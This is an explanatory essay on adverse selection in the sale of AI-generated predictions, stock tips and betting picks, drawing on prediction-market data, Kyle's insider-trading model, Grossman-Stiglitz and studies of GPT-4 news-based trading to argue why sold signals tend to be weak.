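# Adverse selection in the sale of AI predictions, stock tips and betting picks

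## Signals, edges and adverse selection

Adverse selection is the tendency of worse goods or worse sellers to come forward when buyers cannot judge quality. Economists know it best from insurance and used cars, but it applies just as much to the sale of predictions. Someone who can forecast a share price or a football result better than the market can put money on the forecast, so anyone who sells it to strangers invites the suspicion that betting on it would not be profitable. This suspicion applies to every tip seller, meaning anyone who sells picks of stocks, contracts or bets (in betting, often a "tout" or "tipster"), and equally to the AI systems that now produce such picks.

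### A price as a forecast

Every prediction on sale competes with the market price, which is almost free to look up. The clearest case is an event contract, which pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and trades on a prediction market such as Kalshi or Polymarket. If a contract that pays $1 when the central bank cuts interest rates at its next meeting trades at 55 cents, the price implies a 55% chance of a cut. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives this standard reading, which rests on the incentive to trade when you disagree with the price. A trader who thinks the chance is 65% expects to collect 65 cents for every 55 cents spent, so they buy the contract. A trader who thinks it is 40% buys the opposite contract, a "No", for 45 cents and expects to collect 60 cents. Buying the original contract pushes its price up and buying "No" pushes it down, until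 the money on the two sides balances.

The price at which buyers and sellers balance need not equal the average trader's belief. *Makers and Takers*, a study of Kalshi by Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), describes a model by the economist Charles Manski in which traders stake all their wealth on the side they prefer. In that model a price p is compatible with an average belief anywhere from p² to 2p − p², which for a 55-cent contract means anything from 30% to 80%. In models with more cautious traders, the price moves back to the average belief. The case for reading a price as a probability therefore has to rest more on the market's track record than on theory.

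Prediction market prices are good forecasts, with some consistent errors. Bürgi and colleagues compared 313,972 Kalshi prices, from 2021 to April 2025, with outcomes. Events with higher prices did happen more often, but cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied. People who bought at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents returned a small profit. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices in political markets are too close to 50%, which also makes favourites too cheap. In sports, Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that Kalshi prices match outcomes in the middle of a contract's life but diverge sharply from them as expiry approaches. The first two errors are largest near the ends of the price scale, so a price of 55 cents probably does mean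 about a 55% chance.

A seller who advertises a low Brier score may only have chosen easy questions. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast, written as a fraction, and the outcome, written as 1 or 0. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) reports a study of 2.3 million bets in which Kalshi's own researchers found that its prices scored 0.02 just before closing and about 0.09 three months earlier. But two-thirds of the prices that Bürgi and colleagues collected were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents, and accurate prices in those ranges get low scores because the outcome is fairly predictable. A contract correctly priced at 5 cents has an expected score of 0.0475, compared with 0.2475 for one correctly priced at 55 cents.

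### Edge, alpha and exposure

A signal is information or a forecast that shows its holder which way to trade or bet. When a contract trades at 55 cents, a forecast of 55% is not a signal, even if it took skill to make. This is easy to overlook with AI forecasters because their scores look respectable in isolation. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, cites a 2024 benchmark in which the best forecaster built on a language model scored 0.109 on questions that had market prices, where lower is better. The prices alone scored 0.096, so the forecaster, which had them in its prompt, would have done better by copying them. The newer system scored 0.075 when given the price, so a model can add something to a price.

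A forecast is worth trading on only if it differs from the price. If it is also closer to the true probability, the trade makes money on average, before costs. For example, suppose the forecast is 65% and the price is 55 cents. If 65% is closer to the truth than 55%, the true probability must be above 60%, so a buyer at 55 cents pays less than the contract is worth on average.

The reverse does not hold, since a forecast can be further from the truth than the price and still make money. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which compares forecasting skill with market returns, has an example with a true chance of 60% and a price of 50 cents. A forecaster who answers 45% is only 15 points out but buys No, and loses 10 cents a contract on average. A forecaster who answers 90% is 30 points out, buys Yes, and gains 10 cents. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*,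 turn this into a formula. For a particular betting rule, which stakes more the further the forecast lies from the price, expected profit is the sum of two terms less a cost:

profit = (forecast's score − price's score) + (distance between forecast and price) − (cost of moving the price while buying)

With their version of the Brier score, where higher is better, the 90% forecast has a first term of −0.16 and a second of +0.32, so it makes 0.16 if trading costs nothing. A forecast that differs boldly in the right direction can therefore make money even if it is inaccurate.

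An overconfident forecast that picks the right side makes money over time only if the stakes stay modest. The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows fastest over the long run, sets the share of wealth to stake on a contract at (forecast − price) / (1 − price). At a price of 50 cents, a forecaster who puts the chance at 90% stakes 80% of their wealth, while the true chance of 60% would justify 20%. Over many such bets, wealth shrinks by about a quarter per bet, even though each bet has a positive expected profit. Buyers of a tip that gives a direction but no honest probability run the same risk of staking too much.

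Edge is the expected profit per unit staked, after costs, from a forecast better than the market price. Suppose the true chance of the rate cut is 60%. A buyer at 55 cents gains 5 cents on average before costs. Up to April 2025, Kalshi charged whoever accepted an offer on its exchange a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price, or 1.7 cents here. The buyer keeps about 3.3 cents on an outlay of 56.7, an edge of 5.8%. If the true chance were 56%, a forecaster who named it exactly would be more accurate than the market but have no edge, because the fee would exceed the 1-cent gain.

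Bookmakers take their cost through the odds. The usual price on an American point-spread bet, where the weaker team gets a head start in points so that both sides have about an even chance, is −110, as Whelan (2026), in *Betting with a Point Spread*, notes. The bettor risks $110 to win $100. If W is the share of bets won, the bettor breaks even when

100 × W = 110 × (1 − W), so W = 110/210 = 52.38%.

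The two sides of the bet together imply 104.76%, and the 4.76 points above 100 are the overround, the bookmaker's margin built into the odds, or the "vig". Writers use "vig" loosely. Dmochowski (2026), in *The profit-bias identity in sports betting*, finds it used for this 4.8%, for the extra 10% on the stake, and for the 4.5% of all money staked that a bookmaker with balanced bets keeps. Someone who wins 52 bets in 100 does better than a coin flip but still loses money. In the worked example from FOX Sports' *What Is Vig in Sports Betting and How Does It Work* (2026), that bettor wins $5,200 and loses $5,280. At 55% the edge is 5%, so a few wins in a hundred separate a hopeless bettor from a very good one.

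Prediction markets have the same kind of margin in the gap between buying and selling prices. Six days before the US inflation figure for April 2025 was released, a Kalshi user could buy Yes on "above 0.3%" for 32 cents and No for 72 cents, so the pair cost 104 cents but always pays 100.

Judging stock picks requires two more terms, because a stock picker can make money without skill. Exposure is the part of a return that comes from holding the market or a common style of stock, such as small companies or recent risers, and alpha is the rest. Suppose a list of picks gains 18% in a year when the market gains 15%. If its shares typically move 1.2 times as far as the market, exposure accounts for the full 18% (1.2 × 15, leaving interest rates aside), and alpha is zero even though the list beat the market by three points. An investor could have had the same result by borrowing a little and buying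 an index fund. Bets chosen at random, by contrast, lose the bookmaker's margin on average, so a bad betting tipster is somewhat easier to expose than a bad stock picker, whose customers may be content in a rising market.

### From used cars to signals

The theory of why sellers might offer mostly weak signals comes from Akerlof's (1970) paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"* (a lemon is American slang for a bad car). An owner learns how good a car is by driving it, but a buyer cannot tell, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price.

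In his numerical example, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car should change hands. But at a price of $1,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than that offer them for sale. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price falls to $750, more of the better cars leave the market, and the average car on offer is worth $375 to its owner and $562.50 to a buyer. At any price p up to $2,000, the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and three-quarters of p to a buyer. No car sells at any price, even though an informed buyer would gladly take any of them at a price its owner would accept. Cars sell in this example only if buyers value them at least twice as highly as owners do.

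Signals can have the same adverse selection problem as used cars. The seller knows how a forecast was made and perhaps how well it has performed, while a stranger sees a confident pick and a subscription fee. The owner of a strong signal can also use it instead of selling it, so at any given fee, signals that would earn their owners more than the fee tend to stay off the market. This raises the question of why anyone would sell a signal that makes money. The economist Deirdre McCloskey asks an investment counsellor who sells tips, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?"

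Adverse selection is in one respect a worse problem for signals than for cars. In Akerlof's model, a car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so both can gain from a sale. A signal earns roughly the same cents per contract for anyone who trades on it, and less as more people do, so the seller and buyer have no comparable gain to share unless the buyer has much more money to stake.

The analogy with used cars is also loose because forecasters often do not know how good their own forecasts are. Akerlof considers the case where both sides have the same estimate of quality, and finds that trade goes ahead and buyers get average goods. That is a good result for cars but not for signals. Traders on an exchange only swap money among themselves, as Bürgi and colleagues point out about Kalshi, so the average dollar staked there earns nothing before fees and loses money after them. An honest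 seller who does not know whether a signal works is therefore most likely selling one that does not. Adverse selection then removes the exceptions, the signals that do work, from the market.

In the literature on bookmaking, "adverse selection" refers to the bookmaker's risk of dealing with bettors who have private information, which Dmochowski contrasts with explanations based on public bias. The mechanism is the same as in the sale of picks, except that the customer has the private information instead of the seller. A bookmaker who offers everyone the same price attracts bettors who know the price is wrong, so the owner of a good signal can make money from it without selling it.

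Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, brand names and licences, and tip sellers have versions of each in refund offers, published records and registration with a regulator. These probably work less well for predictions. A breakdown in the first month is strong evidence of a bad car, but a lost bet is very weak evidence of a bad tip, because even an excellent bettor loses 45 times in 100.

### The products at issue

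Paid AI stock pickers sell subscribers rankings or lists of shares to buy and sell. AI betting-pick apps sell picks on matches and player statistics, usually against a bookmaker's odds. Trading agents choose trades and place orders with the user's money. General chatbots give tips to anyone who asks, but people mostly pay for them for other reasons. This makes the seller's motive somewhat less suspect, but leaves just as much doubt about whether the tips have an edge.

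Forecasts bought for planning rather than trading can be useful without beating any price. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in a Federal Reserve working paper, recommend Kalshi's prices themselves to researchers and policymakers as a running forecast of the economy. A hospital can likewise use a forecast of patient numbers to staff its wards. The vendor has an obvious reason to sell that forecast, since there is no market in which to bet on those numbers, but the buyer still doesn't know how good it is. In *Machine learning models and the market for lemons*, Wheeler describes a vendor that advertised the "most accurate" health predictions to hospital systems that had little means of checking, and an early-warning system for police that was priced at $900,000 though nobody had evaluated it. Wheeler, who also sells predictive models, reports that bad ones have not yet driven him out of the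 market. He advises buyers to give the vendor one year of their own data, ask for a forecast of the next, and score it themselves.

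## What a private signal is worth and how sharing it lowers the value

The owner of a private signal can trade on it instead of selling it, and the profit they would make is their outside option. Even a perfect forecast can earn only a limited profit, because buying pushes up the price and reduces the gain. The profit also falls as more people trade on the same information, and each copy a tip seller sells adds to this dilution.

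### One informed trader

Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) gave the standard account of what a private signal earns. In the simplest version of the model, a share trades once and then turns out to be worth some amount v. Everyone knows the average of v, which is the starting price m, and its standard deviation σv, which measures how far v typically lands from m. One trader, the "insider", also knows v itself. The insider can be anyone with a forecast that nobody else has, and need not be breaking any law. Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to v, such as needing cash. Their combined order averages zero, with a standard deviation of σu shares.

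Market makers, the dealers who take the other side of these orders, set the price. They see only the total order, not how much of it came from the insider. Because they compete with one another, the price equals the expected value of the share given that total, and they break even on average. The insider's gains therefore come entirely from the noise traders.

To find those gains, suppose that market makers raise the price by λ dollars for every share of net buying:

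price = m + λ × (insider's order + noise traders' order)

The noise traders' order averages zero, so an insider who buys x shares expects to pay m + λx for each and to make

expected profit = x × (v − m − λx)

The expected profit is largest when the order is x = (v − m) / 2λ, which moves the expected price halfway from m to v. The expected profit is then (v − m)² / 4λ, which averages σv² / 4λ over all possible values of v.

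It remains to find λ. Market makers who see heavy buying have to judge how much of it reflects good news, and their best straight-line estimate of v rises with the total order at a rate of

λ = (covariance of v and the total order) / (variance of the total order) = (σv² / 2λ) / (σv² / 4λ² + σu²)

Solving for λ gives σv / 2σu. Prices react strongly when the insider could know a lot, and weakly when there is plenty of other trading to hide in. With this λ, the insider's average profit becomes

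expected profit = ½ × σv × σu

If a share trades at $100, its value has a standard deviation (σv) of $2, and uninformed trading has a standard deviation (σu) of 10,000 shares, then every 100 shares of net buying raise the price by one cent. An insider who knows that the share is worth $103 buys 15,000 shares at an expected price of $101.50 and expects to make $22,500. Buying 30,000 shares would push the expected price to $103 and leave no expected profit. Averaged over good and bad news of all sizes, the signal is worth $10,000.

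The formula implies that even a perfect forecast of a share that hardly anyone trades is worth very little, because there are few uninformed orders to profit from. This is easy to miss when a tip seller advertises accuracy. Doubling the noise trading doubles the insider's profit but leaves the price just as informative. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 3* explains that the extra noise hides the insider better, so the insider trades twice as much, and the two effects cancel out. Whatever the parameter values, trading removes exactly half of the market's uncertainty about v, measured as variance.

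The insider in the example needs about $1.5 million to buy 15,000 shares and would not buy more with extra capital. Someone with $10,000 can buy only about 100 shares and makes about $300. A poor owner therefore gains much less from trading on a signal than a rich one does, which is one reason a good signal might be for sale at all.

### The same signal in many hands

Now suppose that N traders know v, perhaps because the insider has sold it to them. Each chooses an order while taking the others' orders as given. If the other N − 1 traders each buy x shares, the best reply is also x when

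x = (v − m) / ((N + 1) × λ)

Together the traders buy N times this amount, which moves the expected price N/(N + 1) of the way to v. Market makers expect this and adjust λ to σv/σu × √N/(N + 1). Each trader's average profit is then

profit per trader = σv × σu / ((N + 1) × √N)

and the total for all N is √N/(N + 1) times σv × σu. For the share in the example, where σv × σu is $20,000, the figures are:

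| Traders who know v | How far the price moves towards v | Each earns | All earn together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | 67% | $4,714 | $9,428 |
| 10 | 91% | $575 | $5,750 |
| 100 | 99% | $20 | $1,980 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | $0.63 | $632 |

A second trader with the same signal reduces the group's total profit only slightly, but a hundred traders together earn about a fifth of what one would have earned alone. As a fraction of σv × σu, total profit falls from 0.50 with one trader to 0.29 with ten and 0.10 with a hundred. A hundred rational customers would pay at most $1,980 between them for a signal that would have made its owner $10,000, so in this model a seller with enough capital always earns more by trading on the signal alone.

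Total profit shrinks because each share bought raises the price for everyone, while the buyer considers only the effect on their own order. A seller might try to prevent this by telling each of ten customers to buy only 1,500 shares, so that together they buy the 15,000 that a single insider would. A customer who obeys makes $2,250 when the share is worth $103. But if the other nine obey, a customer who buys 8,250 shares makes about $6,800 and leaves the others with roughly $1,240 each. Because the seller cannot see the orders, customers will not keep to the limit.

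Banerjee, Malikov and Prokopev (2025), in *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty*, prove the general result that total profit goes to zero as the number of competing traders grows, while traders who pool their information and act as one keep a total profit that does not. They also find that when traders are very unsure how much noise trading there will be, a fixed number of them can earn more by competing than by colluding, because a colluding group cuts its orders too sharply. This exception does not help a seller with a mass audience, since the total still goes to zero with enough traders.

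Private information also loses value faster when more than one trader has it. In the version of Kyle's model with many rounds of trading, a single insider spreads out the orders, and the information reaches the price gradually. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, gave the same information to several traders and found that they race to trade on it, which moves most of it into the price very quickly. As the time between rounds approaches zero, the price reflects all of the information immediately. An insider with a week to trade on a forecast loses most of that time if one other trader learns it.

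Sellers who publish regularly have a related problem. Cespa (2006), in *Information Sales and Insider Trading with Long-lived Information*, compares an analyst who sells information over time to a monopolist who makes durable goods. Both compete with their own earlier sales, in the analyst's case because the information she sold yesterday is partly reflected in today's price. An insider trading for their own account avoids this by controlling how fast the information gets out.

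### Why a seller might add noise

*A Monopolistic Market for Information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1986) shows how a seller should limit the value a signal loses when many customers trade on it. The seller should make the signal less accurate by adding random error, ideally a different error for each customer. Customers then trust their signals less and trade more cautiously, so the price reflects less of the information. Because the errors are independent, they largely cancel out across a big group of customers and have little effect on the price.

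Their traders are cautious investors, each too small to affect the price, whereas Kyle's are risk-neutral and know that they move it. The same thing happens in Kyle's setting. Write s for the variance of each customer's error divided by the variance of v. When everyone knows how much noise trading to expect, the formulas of Banerjee and colleagues for traders with imperfect signals reduce to a total profit of

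√N × √(1 + s) / (N + 1 + 2s) × σv × σu

With no error, this is the result in the table. But with more than three customers, some error raises the total, which is highest at s = (N − 3)/2. For ten customers, that raises the total from $5,750 to about $7,450. For a hundred, it raises the total from $1,980 to about $7,100, and each customer's share from $20 to $71. *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly* also finds that with more than four competitors, some levels of error leave every trader better off than perfect information would, and that the total no longer shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

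With a hundred customers, the best error has a standard deviation of about $14, while the share's value typically varies by $2. About 45 of the hundred would receive a tip pointing in the wrong direction. The customers would still be better off on average than if all of them had known the truth, but each would find it very hard to tell this seller from one who knows nothing. That undermines the scheme in practice, since buyers will not pay for noisy tips whose quality they cannot check.

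Adding noise also requires the seller to give different customers different tips. A newsletter or paid chat group sends everyone the same pick, which destroys the most value in these models. As the customer base grows, even the best use of noise recovers only about 71% of what a single insider would earn, so noise reduces the loss from selling but still leaves trading more profitable. A well-funded owner needs some other reason to sell, such as an aversion to risk.

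### What a forecast is worth to a bettor

Kyle's formula gives the value of a signal in dollars to someone with enough money to move the market. Most bettors are too small for that, and for them the useful measure is how fast the signal makes their money grow. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give the formula for a bettor who sizes each bet by the Kelly criterion:

growth per bet = D(truth‖price) − D(truth‖forecast)

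D is relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability is from another. For an event that either happens or does not,

D(a‖b) = a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

which is zero when a and b are equal and grows as they move apart. The growth rate is therefore positive only when the forecast is closer to the truth than the price is, by this measure of closeness.

Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and the true chance is 55%. A bettor who forecasts exactly 55% stakes 10% of their wealth. D(0.55‖0.50) is 0.0050 and D(0.55‖0.55) is zero, so their wealth grows by about 0.5% per bet, or 65% over a hundred bets. A bettor who forecasts 60% has also picked the right side, but stakes 20%. D(0.55‖0.60) is 0.0051, which cancels the gain and leaves growth of −0.01% per bet. A bettor who forecasts 65% loses about 1.6% per bet. Bettors who forecast 52% and 58% both earn about 0.3% per bet,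 so small errors of the same size reduce growth by about the same amount in either direction. But the bettor who forecasts 58% stakes 16% of their wealth, while the one who forecasts 52% stakes only 4%.

This explains why professional bettors stake less than the Kelly criterion recommends. Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model, staked only a fraction of the recommended amount in case his estimates were off, according to Grady and colleagues. He also limited his bets because they moved the odds. Staking half is the same as moving the forecast halfway to the price, so a bettor with the overconfident 60% forecast bets as if it were 55% and gets the full 0.5%.

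The formula leaves out the effect of betting on the price. At a fixed price, 0.5% growth is worth about $5 a bet to someone with $1,000 and $5,000 to someone with $1 million, and any number of people can use the same tip without reducing its value. In practice, bets move the price, and growth falls roughly with the square of the gap between the price and the true probability. If other people with the same tip have already pushed the price from 50 to 53 cents, the gap shrinks from five cents to two, but growth drops from 0.5% to 0.08% per bet. Subscribers who act on a tip ten minutes late can easily take on most of the risk and get almost none of the benefit.

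The overround similarly reduces a signal's value. At the usual bookmaker's odds of −110, a bettor who correctly puts the chance at 55% should stake 5.5% of their wealth, which then grows by about 0.14% per bet on average. That is less than a third of the growth the signal would give at fair odds, even before anyone else has heard the tip.

### Why prices cannot reveal everything

Although signals lose value as they spread, *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows that they cannot all become worthless, or prices perfect, when information costs money to obtain. If prices revealed everything, nobody who paid for information could earn the money back, so nobody would pay. Prices would then contain no information, and the first person to do some research could profit from it.

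In their model, traders choose whether to pay for a signal about an asset or to stay uninformed and learn what they can from the price. Random changes in the supply of the asset keep the price from giving the signal away completely. People go on buying the signal until it is worth exactly what it costs:

cost = (1 / 2a) × ln(variance of value given the price / variance of value given the signal)

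Here a measures how strongly traders dislike risk. The ratio inside the logarithm is above 1 whenever the signal contains information the price does not, so if the signal has a positive cost, the price must stay imperfect. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Market Is the Reward* that gathering information must be profitable, so prices can reveal only part of it.

The result also implies that the cheaper a signal is to get, the more accurate the price becomes and the less the signal earns its owner. Suppose anyone can pay a fee to learn v for the share in the table. At $575, ten people pay, each just covers the cost, and their trading leaves 1/11 of the original variance unresolved. At $20, a hundred people pay and about 1% remains. At ten cents, roughly the price of putting a long question to an AI model, about 3,400 people pay, almost none of the variance remains, and together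 they make $340 before subtracting the fee.

Real markets fall well short of eliminating every mispricing. Trading has costs, and a mispricing smaller than those costs can last even when everyone knows about it. A forecast can predict it, but nobody can profit from it. Evidence that an AI model can predict returns therefore doesn't by itself show that the model gives its users an edge.

### GPT-4 and the news

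The best-known evidence that AI dilutes the value of trading signals comes from *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023; latest version October 2025). Lopez-Lira and Tang collected 159,137 news headlines about 4,123 American companies, published between October 2021 and May 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have memorized the price movements that followed the headlines. They asked the model whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term, and scored the answer as 1, 0 or −1.

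A portfolio that bought companies whose news GPT-4 scored as good and bet against those whose news it scored as bad would have gained on 93% of days from the first reaction to overnight news. But that reaction happens before the market opens, so ordinary investors can't trade on it. They could trade on the drift afterwards, the tendency of prices to keep moving in the same direction. If the portfolio traded at the first market open after the news and closed its positions at the end of that day, it would have gained on 58% of days and earned an average of 0.34% a day before costs. Most of this, 0.26 percentage points, came from betting against companies with bad news. The drift was strongest in small companies and lasted about two days.

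The returns then shrank. Lopez-Lira and Tang measure them with the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much returns vary, scaled to a year. A long-run investment in the whole stock market has a ratio well below 1. The strategy based on GPT-4 had a ratio of 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Their theory predicts such a fall because people who trade on the same reading of the news push the price towards the value it implies, which leaves less profit to make.

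Lopez-Lira and Tang call the link with AI adoption suggestive, and it should be read with some caution. The largest drop, from 6.54 to 3.68, came before most investors had anything like this tool. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and released GPT-4 in March 2023, so no one can have used GPT-4 to compete away the returns of 2022. Lopez-Lira and Tang cite evidence that hedge funds began adopting generative AI in 2022, which may explain part of the drop. Chance may also have contributed, because a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2 when measured over three months and about 1.6 over five. The whole decline is probably too large to be luck, but the steps within it are not reliable. When the two researchers restate the result in a paper with Chen and colleagues, they drop the caution and write that predictability "declines as LLM adoption expands".

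Trading costs make timing less important for the ordinary buyer of tips. Before costs, the strategy returned about 700% over the whole period. If each purchase and later sale costs 0.05%, the return falls to just over 300%, and at 0.10% it falls to just over 100%. At 0.20% the strategy loses money, because every day it replaces nearly all of its holdings, both the stocks it buys and those it bets against. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could profit from it. Replacing only a quarter of the portfolio each day helps a little, giving a Sharpe ratio of 1.34 at a cost of 0.10%, against 1.29 for full daily trading.

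The pattern across kinds of news fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument fairly well. Prices reacted fully and at once to earnings reports and clinical trial results, which many well-paid people watch for, and GPT-4's scores predicted no further drift. Drift followed less prominent news, such as insiders' share dealings and dividend announcements. After bad news, prices drifted for small companies but not for the largest third. The remaining drift was mostly in places where few people had found it worth looking and where, by Kyle's formula, there is less money to be made.

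Other public text may still hold value that prices miss. *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule* (Lehner and Lopez-Lira, 2026) finds that language models with a fixed training cutoff extract information from earlier public text that is associated with companies' later performance and share returns, beyond what standard valuation measures capture. This is harder to explain as a delay of a day or two in the market's response, and it suggests that prices do not fully reflect even information that is already public. The paper does not show how much of that value would remain after many people had asked a model for the same information.

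### A model that everyone can query

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, November 2026) models what happens to prices when investors' forecasting tools improve. Each investor in the model has the public record, such as past prices and company payouts, and one imperfect private clue, such as news of strong orders at a supplier. Better AI extracts more from the public record but gives no one new facts.

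The size of an investor's reaction to the private clue is

response to the clue = (weight of the clue in the forecast) / (aversion to risk × remaining uncertainty)

Better AI has two opposing effects on how much investors trade on private information. If the public record already indicates that sales will be strong, the supplier's news changes the forecast less, so investors give it less weight. Better AI also reduces the remaining uncertainty, which encourages larger positions. Shimao proves that, under the model's assumptions, the first effect is larger when investors first deploy the better AI, so they trade less on what only they know and the price reflects less of it.

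Shimao measures the loss by the precision of new private information in prices, meaning how clearly private news stands out from unrelated trading in a price. In the main numerical example, precision falls from 2.47 before advanced AI arrives to 2.26 when investors first deploy it, and to 2.07 after they retrain their models on the resulting prices. The total fall is about 16%, which corresponds to a typical error about 9% larger if precision has its usual meaning of one divided by the variance of the error. In one example, much of the additional loss from retraining came from investors who had not bought the better AI but had updated their old models on the changed prices.

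Prices also became more useful to investors who cannot do the advanced analysis, because they can get part of it from prices once others have traded on it. In a numerical example where advanced AI spreads, these investors learn about 36% more from prices, while the information that prices add to the advanced analysis falls by about 13%. The benefit of upgrading to the better AI drops from 0.0233 to 0.0102 in the model's units. Shimao's formula for that benefit has the same form as Grossman and Stiglitz's condition. Extra computing power is worth only what it reveals beyond the price and the clues an investor already has.

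These results come from a model, and the tests outside it are modest. In 58,807 company quarters of American data, adding current market information such as the share price reduced the errors of a simple earnings forecast by 0.60% and those of a richer one by 0.14%. This is consistent with the idea that simpler forecasters learn more from prices. Shimao also gave two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the same hypothetical private research estimate in 50 cases. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its forecast about 6% less in response. Neither test shows that actual share prices have become less informative about new facts.

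All of these arguments suggest that a pick from a chatbot anyone can consult is worth little. If the chatbot derives the pick from public news, anyone who asks can get it, including funds with faster connections and lower trading costs. In Kyle's model, this means that N, the number of traders with the signal, is very large and nobody controls it. A tip seller who passes on such a pick has no exclusive signal to dilute, and the buyer could have gotten the same pick by asking the chatbot.

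Two people who ask a chatbot about the same share may get different advice, because its answers are partly random. This randomness acts a little like the personal noise that Admati and Pfleiderer recommend. Lopez-Lira and Tang switched it off to make their results reproducible, but ordinary users leave it on. Errors that come from the model's training data and how it weighs that data are common to all its users, however, and do not cancel out. When a shared error sends many people into the same trade, they push the price away from the share's value and then lose money when it corrects. Researchers would have to observe AI agents trading live to learn how often they crowd together in this way.

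A user can still get an edge from a public model by giving it information that others lack. The supplier's news is worth as much to someone with a chatbot as to someone without one, or slightly less if Shimao is right, and a good model may help the user judge what the news implies. Speed can also help. By Lopez-Lira and Tang's figures, prices absorbed the headlines within about two days, and most of the drift came on the first day. A weekly list of picks based on such headlines would mostly reach subscribers after prices had moved.

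## Which sellers come to market

Someone with plenty of money earns more by trading on a good signal than by selling it, while someone without a signal gives up no trading profits by selling picks. Whether a buyer is likely to meet a skilled or an unskilled seller depends mainly on how much skilled sellers could earn by trading for themselves and how easily other people can imitate them.

### Skilled and unskilled sellers

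Suppose that a subscriber who follows a skilled seller's picks gains V dollars a year, and that an unskilled seller's picks are worth nothing. Subscribers cannot tell the two apart, so every seller charges the same fee. The most a sensible subscriber will pay is V times q, the share of sellers who are skilled. A seller with n subscribers therefore earns

income from selling = n × q × V

A skilled owner who must choose between betting and selling compares this income with the outside option, B, and sells only if

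q ≥ B / (n × V)

An unskilled seller has no outside option and almost no costs, so any income at all is reason enough to sell.

Suppose each seller has 1,000 subscribers, and a real signal is worth $300 a year to each of them. A skilled bettor who could earn $40,000 alone sells only if q, the share of sellers who are skilled, is at least 40,000/300,000, or 13.3%, which means a fee of $40. With ten skilled sellers, the market can hold 75 sellers in all, 65 of them unskilled. If one more unskilled seller enters, each seller's income drops to $39,474 and the ten skilled bettors go back to betting. Subscribers who understand what has happened then pay nothing, so the unskilled sellers lose their income too. No unskilled seller had a reason to stay out, since each was making about $40,000 a year from worthless picks.

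Skilled bettors differ in what they could earn alone, and those who could earn the most leave first. Suppose the ten have outside options of $10,000, $20,000 and so on up to $100,000. With 20 unskilled sellers, everyone earns $100,000 and all ten sell. A 21st pushes income below $100,000, so the top bettor leaves. The remaining nine then earn exactly $90,000, just enough to keep the bettor with the next-highest outside option. Each additional unskilled seller drives out one more skilled bettor, and once there are 30 unskilled sellers, no skilled bettors remain. Used cars leave Akerlof's market in the same order, from best to worst.

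The formula overstates what some subscribers would pay, because it leaves out the money that bad picks usually lose. Gaining $300 a year at a 5% edge requires staking $6,000, and coin-flip picks at odds of −110 lose about $273 on that amount. Subscribers who would have made equally bad bets anyway are no worse off, but those who start betting because of the subscription bear the whole loss. They would pay only 300q − 273(1 − q), which is negative when q is below about 48%. For the skilled bettor to earn $40,000, q would then need to be about 55%, which allows at most eight unskilled sellers for every ten skilled ones.

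The example also assumes that subscribers bet far more than the owner. To make $40,000 at a 5% edge, the owner stakes $800,000 a year, while 1,000 subscribers stake a total of $6 million. If that much money moves the odds and cuts each subscriber's gain to $100, the skilled bettor needs q to be at least 40%, and the market fails when the 16th unskilled seller enters.

### Cheaper imitation

Only cost limits the number of unskilled sellers. Suppose customers expect a written analysis of every match. A skilled bettor has already done that work to find the bets, but an imitator has to do it from scratch and gives up a $45,000 salary. Unskilled sellers then stop entering once there are 56 of them, when each seller earns about $45,500, and the skilled sellers stay. If a language model writes the analysis and the imitator gives up only $1,000 worth of time, imitators keep entering and the market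 fails. In general, when the supply of imitators is unlimited, skilled sellers can stay in the market only if an imitator's costs exceed a skilled seller's by at least B.

The economist Michael Spence used the same logic in the 1970s to explain how job applicants prove their ability. He argued that effort convinces an employer only if it is easier for able people. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much tailoring a proposal helped freelancers get hired before and after ChatGPT. They studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024, and used a language model to score how closely proposals were tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired by as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. In the last few months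 of the data, the effect was equivalent to a $14.85 cut.

Applications per job rose from 28.9 to 62.7, and the share of applicants who had never won a job on the platform rose from 71% to 84%. Other changes in the job market may have contributed, so Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market with written proposals removed and everything else held fixed. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This was partly because able workers tended to cost more, so they were hired less when employers had little besides price to judge by. The skilled bettor's outside option has the same effect, since the people most worth hiring also need the most pay to take part.

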